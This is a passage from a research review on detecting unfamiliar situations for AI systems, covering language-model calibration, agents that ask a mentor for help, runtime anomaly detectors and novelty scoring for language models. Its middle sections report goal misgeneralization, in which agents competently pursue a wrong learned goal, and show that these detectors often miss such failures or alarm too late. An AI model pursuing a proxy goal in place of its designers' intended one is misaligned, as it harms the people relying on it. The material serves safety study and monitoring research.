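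Language models provide a good test because outsiders usually don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot measure novelty directly. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Nguyen X. Khanh and Tu Trinh gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from 5 datasets. They took the highest probability a model assigned to any answer letter as its confidence. Plaut summarises the results in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

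A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Its confidence predicts correctness if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

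Models trained only to predict text are well calibrated, and earlier work found that their calibration improves as they become more capable. Models further trained as chat assistants are poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones are no better calibrated. In both groups, confidence still predicted correctness, and it was a better predictor in more capable models. The extra training seems to distort the information about uncertainty without destroying it. A designer could therefore set a confidence threshold using a few hundred questions with known answers, without assuming that a model with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

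This supports the claim that a score can show where errors are likely, although the score here is confidence and the study did not test how familiar the questions were. The questions were also multiple choice, unlike most uses of these models, so a wrong answer could only be one of three or four listed letters. The study therefore has little bearing on what a model does when it can write any text or take any action.

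Uncertainty estimates can also help an agent that takes many steps. *ENCP* (2026) tests a program that follows written directions through a building. At each step, the method builds a set of possible next moves, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set is too large, the program requests help and a simulator supplies the correct move.

| When the program asks for help | Share of steps with help | Share of trips that succeed |
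|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 possible moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 possible moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 possible move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The simulator has access to the whole map, and its moves are always correct. Correct moves at random moments would also have raised the success rate, so the table alone doesn't show how much the program gained by requesting them at the right moments.

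### Agents that pursue the wrong goal competently

An agent can confidently do the wrong thing, and its confidence is then a poor guide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives clear examples of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

In their best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of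 the level.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards did not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and moving right doesn't require recognising coins.

They created the same ambiguity in other games:

- In Maze, the agent is a mouse that has to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was.
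- In a second version of Maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In Keys and Chests, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

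These experiments show why a novelty score alone cannot predict which behaviour will appear. An agent that learned to seek coins and one that learned to go right could behave identically on every training level. On a new level with the coin in the middle, the first will stop at the coin and the second will run past it. A score that compares the picture of that level with the training pictures will be the same for both agents, even if the score is perfect.

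A score computed from an agent's features could differ between the two, but the score alone doesn't identify a goal. Someone would have to watch agents in novel situations to learn which scores go with which behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment is ambiguous between goals, an agent may do perfectly well there and competently pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. It also suggests that the agent's own model of the world would help to predict its behaviour, since that model determines which actions look best to it.

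### When to ask for help

A detector might still be useful if it led the agent to ask for help before going wrong. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always on the right, and another, the "expert", with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the detector's score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the agent's next action. The researchers varied the threshold and compared average reward at equal rates of asking for help.

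They began with five scores based on the agent's probabilities for its possible actions, such as the highest probability and the entropy. The agent did better with each of the five than it did without help, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already made its mistake.

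The rates at which the agent asked for help suggest that these scores changed little in the new levels. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the values from training levels. With a threshold that flagged 20% of steps in training, the agent asked for help on very nearly 20% of steps in the new levels. Overall, moving the coin to the wrong place left the agent about as sure of its actions as before.

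They next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It did better with the agent's last-layer features than with the game's images, and the image version barely beat the action scores. The coin takes up few pixels, while backgrounds and monsters vary a lot between ordinary levels.

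An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did clearly better than all five action scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

#### Whether the agent registers the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks on the new levels themselves to find out how much better a rule for asking could be. A real designer wouldn't have these levels in advance, but the networks provide a standard for comparison. Both far outperformed every other method. The one using images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one using the first agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were and where a good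 jump mattered.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This would be the same failure that Li and colleagues found in the classifier that confused dogs with cats. The evidence is indirect, since it shows that ledges were more useful than coins to a network trained on those features. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so at least some CoinRun agents may respond to it slightly.

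#### Why a simple timer did well

A follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut describes, changed the setup so that the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its highest action probability is low. Under the other, which Plaut calls Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at each step, regardless of what is on the screen. Deep SVDD and an ensemble of networks did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

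Heuristic is the same rule as the random baseline in the earlier study. It works as a rough timer, because the chance that the agent has asked grows with the time it has spent on the level. After *n* steps, with probability *q* per step, that chance is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the agent solves half of the levels within 50 steps and gets stuck for 500 steps on the other half. With q = 0.005, it asks for help on 22% of the levels it would have solved and 92% of those it would have failed, or 57% overall. An agent that asks for help on a random 57% of levels leaves 43% of the failures without help, compared with 8% for the timer.

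The timer therefore responds to a lack of success, which is closer than novelty to what the designer cares about. Low confidence may work for a similar reason, since the agent's confidence in the earlier study dropped at the wall. In that study, a single expert action at the wall could not help much, because control immediately returned to an agent that tended to go right. Under the new rules, the expert can keep control long enough to walk back to the coin.

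As Plaut acknowledges, the timer works only because going to the wall does no damage in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, most requests for help would come too late. None of the methods had more than moderate success. The result counts against these detectors, but it does not show that a timer would work in general.

### Better features and richer training

Defenders of detection can reply that the CoinRun agent's training was unusually narrow. It learned only from rewards, in one game, and nothing required it to represent coins. An agent that also learned to reconstruct its images, as DreamerV3 does, or started from a large pretrained vision model would be more likely to represent them. The network trained on images from the new levels shows that the relevant information was on the screen. But a detector would still have to treat a misplaced coin as more significant than an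 unusual arrangement of monsters, and better features alone would not make it do so.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, putting the coin in a random place on 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. In Maze, however, the mouse continued to rely on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

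The designer of these levels already knew that the coin's position was the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces the need for such knowledge by training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that always heads for the corner does badly in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method finds those mazes and trains on them more, even if they are rare. It cannot find them if the level generator never produces them.

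Another approach lets the agent learn after conditions change. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning without rewards on levels with misplaced coins, and went for the coin. An agent can learn from the new levels that the coin and the wall are separate, but not which of them the designer wanted, so ACE's success must also depend on some built-in preference that happened to favour the coin.

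Designers can also train an agent to decide when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave language model agents a reward or penalty for each question they put to a person. The agents got better at asking when they needed to and not asking when they didn't, and they completed more tasks. Models trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa. These results are much more encouraging than the CoinRun results, but the agents had feedback on when help was worth having, and an off-the-shelf novelty detector doesn't use such feedback. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder problem in its benchmark, YRC-Bench, where the agent never interacts with the expert during training and must also cope with new conditions.

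### Predicting the behaviour itself

Some methods predict which behaviour will appear, but they use more than a novelty score. One is to read the policy itself, which a person can do if the policy is simple enough, but not if it is a network with millions of weights. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. Before anyone tested the agent on a novel level of one grid world, its tree showed that it had learned the wrong goal. If a tree checks the agent's position but never the goal's, the agent will go to the same place after the goal moves.

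Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach either one coloured shape, such as a red cross, or two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

The choices were orderly enough for Brown and Young to give each object a score for each agent. The chance that an agent chose A over B depended only on the difference between the two objects' scores. In an analysis of 108 of the agents, these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 90% of held-out pairs.

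Their model then derives such scores from training alone. In the simplest case, training on a goal raises the value V of every other object *x* according to its similarity to that goal:

V(x) = V(goal) × similarity(x, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

Suppose a shared shape adds 4 to the similarity and a shared colour adds 1, and training gives a red cross a value of 5. A blue cross then has a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4, and a red ring has a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. When the agent chooses between the two, it picks the blue cross with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

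The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. A version fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two. Early goals had a lasting effect, so a model that used only the latest goal did worse.

When objects matched their goal in shape or colour but not both, these agents usually followed shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. A detector could correctly flag every one of those mazes as novel without indicating which feature an agent would follow.

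Brown and Young's predictions also depended on having watched many similar agents choose between those same objects. That is feasible with small mazes, where novel situations are easy to try out. Other agents may be harder to predict. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice between them was often inexplicable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers cannot fully predict which behaviours will result from the several kinds of training that today's large models go through.

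## Whether an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation while acting in it

Even if designers cannot predict what an agent will do under new conditions, they might be able to detect those conditions while the agent is running. This differs from detecting unfamiliar photographs given to a classifier, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. A self-driving car that steers slightly wrong on an unusual bend gets closer to the verge, where it has less experience and is more likely to steer wrong again. Some changes may also be undetectable until the agent takes a particular action. For example, a robot's sensors will not show that a box is 20 times as heavy as usual until the robot tries to lift it.

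Successive observations also depend on one another. Ten odd frames in a row may all come from one patch of glare, so they are much weaker evidence of an unfamiliar situation than ten odd photographs from separate sources. But the order of the frames is informative too, and a small deviation that lasts 50 steps can be stronger evidence than a single large one.

### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar dynamics

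In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of unfamiliarity. An agent may reach a state it rarely or never met in training, or the environment may respond to its actions differently than before. In the second case, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* has changed.

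A detector that examines states one at a time can miss a change in the dynamics. Hodge and colleagues mention software designed for Celsius in a system that otherwise uses Fahrenheit. At 3 °C, the software receives 37, which is plausible for a hot afternoon and would pass any sensible range check. The fault would show only in how the readings change, for instance if the heating raised them by almost twice the usual amount. Conversely, a detector that checks only the dynamics would miss that a drone had drifted over a crowd, because the drone would still respond normally to its controls.

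Comparing whole paths also leaves open what counts as familiar. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, point out that if we add up the distances between corresponding points, a path that is close to the training paths but quite different in shape looks more familiar than one that has the same shape as the training paths but is further away.

### Prediction error

One way to detect unfamiliar dynamics is to learn what normally happens next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe a leading version, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM):

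1. Record many transitions (state, action, next state) under normal conditions.
2. Train several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a bell curve of possible next states.
3. While the agent runs, draw several guesses ŝ′ from each network's curve.
4. Compare the guesses with the state s′ that actually follows, and keep the smallest squared distance:

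novelty = min over guesses of ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Suppose a robot tries to lift a box, and the guesses for how far it will rise are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 centimetres. If the box rises by 1.9 centimetres, the nearest guess is off by 0.1, so the score is 0.1² = 0.01. If the box looks the same as any other but is unusually heavy and rises by only 0.4 centimetres, the nearest guess is off by 1.4, so the score is 1.4² = 1.96.

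Disagreement between the networks would not work here, because it measures only how their predictions differ from one another, and they would all still predict about 2 centimetres. Disagreement is better suited to finding gaps in training. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. They train several networks to estimate future rewards, find the simulated conditions where the estimates diverge, and train the policy further on those conditions before deployment. They tested the method on simulated control tasks and a four-legged robot.

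A high prediction error doesn't always indicate novelty, because some familiar events are hard to predict. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of high error: too few similar examples, randomness in the outcome, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that failed to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. A television showing static, for example, would produce high errors however long the agent had watched it.

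### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues remove the randomness by changing what the network has to predict. They create a target network *f* with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the observations *x* that the agent has met. The novelty score is the remaining error:

novelty = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's outputs are meaningless, but they are fixed for each observation, and the second network is large enough to copy them. A high error is therefore mostly due to a shortage of similar training examples.

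This makes the score a rough substitute for counting visits. In a small environment, a designer can count how often the agent has been in each state and treat 1/√n as the novelty after *n* visits. Counts are useless with camera images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. In random network distillation, training on one image also lowers the error on similar ones. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on pictures of the digit 0 mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on new pictures of that digit. Ordinary training did not make the second network match the target everywhere, which would have made every input look familiar.

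The score is meant to encourage exploration by rewarding agents for reaching states with a high error. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare, an agent that received only this reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The score also rose when an agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, events that were rare but not new to the agent.

The method has two limitations as a detector. It ignores actions, so it detects changed dynamics only once they have led to unusual observations. The original version also rescales each input by its usual spread and cuts it off at 5 standard deviations, so readings 6 and 60 standard deviations from normal look identical.

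### Conformal calibration

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one using familiar runs, and limits the false alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

Suppose an agent completes nine normal runs, and the highest novelty score in each is, in order,

1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1.

The designer will accept false alarms in 20% of normal runs. Multiplying 9 + 1 by 0.8 gives 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest value, 2.4. If a tenth run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 2.4 only if it takes the ninth or tenth place, and the probability of that is 2/10. In general, with *n* runs and an acceptable rate δ, the threshold is the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

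A new run in a familiar situation will raise an alarm with probability at most δ if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent runs from one source meet this condition. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of nine runs could produce a higher false-alarm rate.

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor at separating familiar runs from unfamiliar ones. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it. The guarantee does not set a minimum for how many unfamiliar runs the detector catches.

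The example's use of whole runs also matters. Neighbouring steps are too similar to be exchangeable, and a low false-alarm rate per step can mean a high rate per run. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar steps would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of familiar 50-step runs if the steps were independent.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) calibrate a threshold for novelty scores on whole successful runs. They let the threshold vary with time, because scores are often lowest at the start of a run, and they bound the chance that a successful run ever crosses it.

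Prashant and colleagues offer a guarantee that their detector will catch at least a share 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct each next state given the state before it. Rare transitions should produce large reconstruction errors. They collect errors from the training environment and flag a new transition if all five of its errors reach a threshold.

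The threshold they specify is the δ quantile of the familiar errors, which is the 50th smallest of 1,000 errors when δ = 0.05. If unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as familiar ones, each network's error will exceed the threshold for at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions, but also for about 95% of familiar ones. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers the false alarm rate, to 77% if their errors are independent, but it lowers the guaranteed detection rate by the same amount. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. No calibration on familiar data alone could do better, because the data contains no information about how large the unfamiliar errors will be.

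Their experiments are more useful than the guarantee because they report AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. They altered properties such as gravity and mass, or disturbed the agent's actions, in four simulated control tasks. Their detector's AUROC, averaged over unfamiliar states and unfamiliar dynamics, was between 0.76 and 0.88, which was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the best rival's on every task. Some of the randomly chosen settings will have been close to the training values, so a perfect score was impossible.

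### Two simple statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, test how much of this machinery is necessary. An earlier detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each sensor over a short stretch of time. DEEDEE uses two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

similarity = 1.5 × exp(−Σᵢ (x_latest − xᵢ)² / σ²)

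With σ = 1, the similarity is 1.37 if each earlier reading differs from the latest by 0.1, and almost zero if each differs by 1. The mean responds to a lasting shift in level, such as a sensor that reads too high, while the similarity responds to a change in how much the signal fluctuates. For each sensor, an isolation forest turns the two numbers into a score. This method rates a point as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. DEEDEE then averages the scores across sensors.

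The main tests used Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Aljaafari and colleagues added noise to either the agent's observations or the state, with the noise at each step depending on earlier steps. Across the 24 combinations of task and noise, the mean AUROC was 0.82 for DEEDEE, 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

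DEEDEE was much worse than PEDM at detecting severe changes to the Reacher arm's actions or the forces on it. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM's was 0.95 to 0.99. We would expect this, since DEEDEE never compares an action with its result. But DEEDEE did better than PEDM when the arm's mass changed severely, and on every test with Pusher, another robot arm, except one with a severe change of mass.

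### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Aljaafari and colleagues compared scores before and after each anomaly began, within the same run. Mittag and colleagues show in *OOD-RL-Bench* that this comparison can mislead, because novelty scores often rise towards the end of a normal run, for example as a spacecraft nears the ground. A detector can then appear to recognise an anomaly when it is only responding to the passage of time.

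For each faulty run, they also do a normal run with the same random seed and compare the two scores at the same step. This correction lowered the AUROC of a detector based on how fast nearby trajectories diverge from 0.90 to 0.54. Natural drift might therefore explain part of DEEDEE's results too.

*OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simple landing simulation with eight state variables. The faults began after a third of each 500-step run, leaving 334 steps to detect them. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.87. The table gives the most accurate detector's results for seven of the faults.

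| Fault | AUROC | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 1.00 | 0 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 1.00 | 1 |
| Engine command that sticks | 0.92 | 45 |
| Every movement larger than normal | 0.93 | 297 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | 0.87 | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.70 | 323 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.64 | 334 (no alarm) |

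Faults that make the readings look strange are easy to detect, but most faults in how the world responds are harder. Late readings are hard to detect because each was correct a moment earlier. This test may exaggerate the difficulty, since Mittag and colleagues added the delay to a recording of the agent flying with correct readings. An agent that steered the lander by late readings might fly so badly that the fault became obvious.

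The same researchers later published a larger comparison, with 15 detectors, six simulated environments and ten separately trained agents in each. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a detector, ACTI, that addresses the problem of familiar events that are hard to predict. One network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Another works backwards, predicting the current state from the next state and the same action. For each transition, ACTI computes

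contrast = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a),

where q is the probability density that each model assigns to what happened. If an event is hard to predict in both directions, the subtraction should cancel the difficulty. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations the contrast lies from its normal value at that step of a run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

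ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, and took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 0.917 and 222 microseconds for PEDM. Its lead was greatest for the mildest faults, where its AUROC was 0.92 and PEDM's was 0.83. Removing ACTI's backward model did not significantly change the AUROC. It slightly improved the balance of correct to false alarms across thresholds and shortened the detection delay by about two steps. Mittag and colleagues recommend the version with only the forward model.

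For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. This gain is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores each transition separately, so PEDM might catch up if it also averaged its scores. Including the agent's action added much less, 0.010, although the benefit had seemed to be 0.09 in a pilot study that compared early and late parts of the same run.

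The high averages also depend on which faults the comparison covers. Only four of the nine kinds of fault met the selection rules in every environment, and three of those four alter recorded readings. Late readings met the rules in only two environments, where ACTI's AUROC for them was about 0.68.

### Detection delay

A detector can be good at ranking faulty moments above normal ones and still raise the alarm too late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the best average AUROC but took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and acting 50 times a second would cover 109 metres in that many steps.

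The main cause was the threshold, which was the highest score PEDM had given to any normal transition set aside for calibration. In the later comparison, the threshold was the 95th percentile of normal scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, or 5 metres for the same car. The faults and environments also differed, so the threshold may not explain all of the improvement.

This threshold shortens the delay but flags 5% of normal steps, or about 50 in a run of 1,000. These false alarms make the delay hard to interpret. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, whether or not anything was wrong. Real false alarms come in clusters, so the wait for one is usually longer, but luck could still explain part of a short delay. A fair comparison of delays would hold the false alarm rate per run constant.

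Similarly, the 20-step average that improved ACTI's accuracy delayed its alarms by about four steps. Calibrating the score separately for each moment of a run both improved accuracy slightly and made alarms come 16 steps earlier.

### Whether an alarm makes the agent safer

How early an alarm has to come depends on what can go wrong. Haider and colleagues measured this for a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. In its training environment, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then made five changes and ran 100 attempts with each. They counted an attempt as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

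By the usual measure, the three detectors they tested did well. Their average AUROC for telling changed environments from the original was 0.89 to 0.90. To find out whether the alarms would have helped, Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous attempt and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the drop no longer happened. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment at which freezing would work. These are the results for PEDM, the best of the three:

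| Change | Successful attempts | Attempts with a dangerous drop | Dangerous attempts with a timely alarm | Other attempts with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 29% | 100% |

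The three detectors raised a timely alarm in an average of 52% to 65% of dangerous attempts, but they also raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the other attempts. The comparison is a little harsh, because an alarm at any point in a harmless attempt counts against the detector. The figures for the moving box are also low partly because freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops. The study appears to count the other 41 as misses, so even a perfect detector would have reached only 40%.

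Still, most of the unnecessary alarms correctly identified something new. The sphere was new, and the detector flagged it whether or not the arm was about to drop it. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detection is very sensitive but not specific to danger. It is also hard to guess which changes are harmless. In its stacking example, Fraunhofer treated a larger cube as safe and a sphere as the real problem, but this arm did far worse with the larger box.

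Römer and colleagues try to make alarms more specific by adding a second condition for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. One score applies random network distillation to the features from which the policy chooses its actions. The other measures the policy's uncertainty as the entropy of many sampled action sequences. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, its sampled actions form two tight clusters, which have much lower entropy than actions scattered in all directions. The system raises an alarm only if both scores stay high for a short time, so an unfamiliar scene does not trigger one if the policy's uncertainty is low. The combined alarm cannot be more frequent than either one alone, so the conformal limit on false alarms still applies.

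In five simulated and real environments, this method predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, and was better at ignoring harmless novelty. It should help most when an unfamiliar scene makes the policy uncertain about which action to take. An agent like the one in CoinRun, which confidently ran past the coin, would probably fail without triggering an alarm, because its action uncertainty would stay low.

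## Whether anything is still unfamiliar to a model trained on most public text

The agents in the last section trained in narrow simulations, so an experimenter could create an unfamiliar situation by making a box heavier. It is harder to say what would be unfamiliar to a large language model, which learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Some argue that such broad training leaves very little outside the training distribution. Critics reply that new tasks, new combinations of familiar things and long interactions are still outside it.

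Counts of shared phrases give the first view some support. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared held-out documents from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with the part used for training. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out arXiv paper also appeared in the training part. For GitHub code, the figure was 77%. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for text that the OLMo 2 language models had not trained on, and rejected a candidate if 20% or more of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or word pieces) were in the training data. No candidate passed from arXiv or from a collection of mathematical proofs and code.

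A task can be unfamiliar even when its wording is familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the rule for a task, the tools or the safety policy can change after training. A company might connect a model to an ordering system in which "close" means "cancel and refund". Every word in the system's manual is common, but no training text contains that rule. Tamang and colleagues add that performance can drop abruptly when a model works in another language or in highly specialised jargon.

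There are also too many combinations of features for any training set to include them all. If a request has five features, such as its topic and format, with 1,000 options for each, there are 10¹⁵ possible combinations. OLMo 2 1B, a small model, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so at least 99.6% of the combinations cannot have appeared in its training data. But a model may handle a new combination if it has learned the parts and how to put them together, like the network in the earlier example that adds digit by digit. People who think little is unfamiliar are usually thinking of the parts, not the whole requests their critics have in mind.

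In a long interaction, the model reads more and more of its own text. If its writing differs from human writing by an average of D in log-probability per token, a typical text of n tokens that it writes is about e^(nD) times as probable under the model as under human writing. With D = 0.01, this factor is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. People would therefore practically never have written almost any of the model's long transcripts. The difference may be harmless, such as a slight preference for certain words, or it may be a small mistake that later steps build on. Reinforcement learning makes such text more familiar to the model, because it trains on its own attempts.

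Some inputs may still be unfamiliar to a model that fits public text well on average. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More than Statistical Generalization* argues that two models with the same test loss can behave very differently. Situations that are rare in the test data barely affect the average loss, so the models can behave differently in those situations without a measurable difference in loss.

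### Why text is hard to score

It is unclear which distribution "familiar" refers to, because companies seldom publish their training data and training has several stages, each with its own data. A language model, like a reinforcement learning agent, also has no fixed classes that could define novelty. *OODBench* (2026) raises the same problem for models that combine images and text.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, so that the researchers could obtain text that was certainly unfamiliar to it. The stories should contain essentially no typing errors, so the researchers could create unfamiliar text by adding some. That works for a toy model, but the training data of a model trained on the web contains countless typing errors.

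A natural score for text measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the last token is a rare surname with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11, even if the sentence is about an ordinary subject.

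Without the division by n, the score depends mainly on length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while 200 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on messages from online newsgroups and used low total probability to detect sentences from film reviews. The review sentences were much shorter than the messages, so they almost always had a higher total probability, and the AUROC was 0.008.

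### Comparing two models, or two embeddings

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to divide by the probability from the fine-tuned model:

novelty = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A rare surname or a long text lowers both probabilities, so much of the effect cancels in their ratio. This is the density ratio discussed earlier, with the base model as the guess about what novel inputs look like. Zhang and colleagues chose the base model because they consider it plausible that a large language model covers the breadth of human language. On the film reviews, the AUROC rose from 0.008 to 1.000.

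The ratio was less accurate when the novel text resembled the familiar text. On CLINC150, where familiar requests to a digital assistant fall into 150 classes and novel ones into none, its AUROC was 0.92, while a method that used the class labels reached 0.98. On text-message spam, the ratio scored 0.87 and plain probability scored 0.96. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters, so a model of ordinary language represents their messages poorly.

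The ratio worked less well on short questions. For a version of Llama 2 tuned on mathematics, its AUROC for detecting general questions from the SQuAD collection was only 0.21. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the tuned model answer each question and scored the answer too. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model calculated that 60% of states have them and gave 30 as its final answer. Using the ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.74. For a model tuned on law, however, that score had an AUROC of only 0.39, while the ratio for the answer without the question had one of 0.91. A designer without examples of both kinds of question would not know which version to use.

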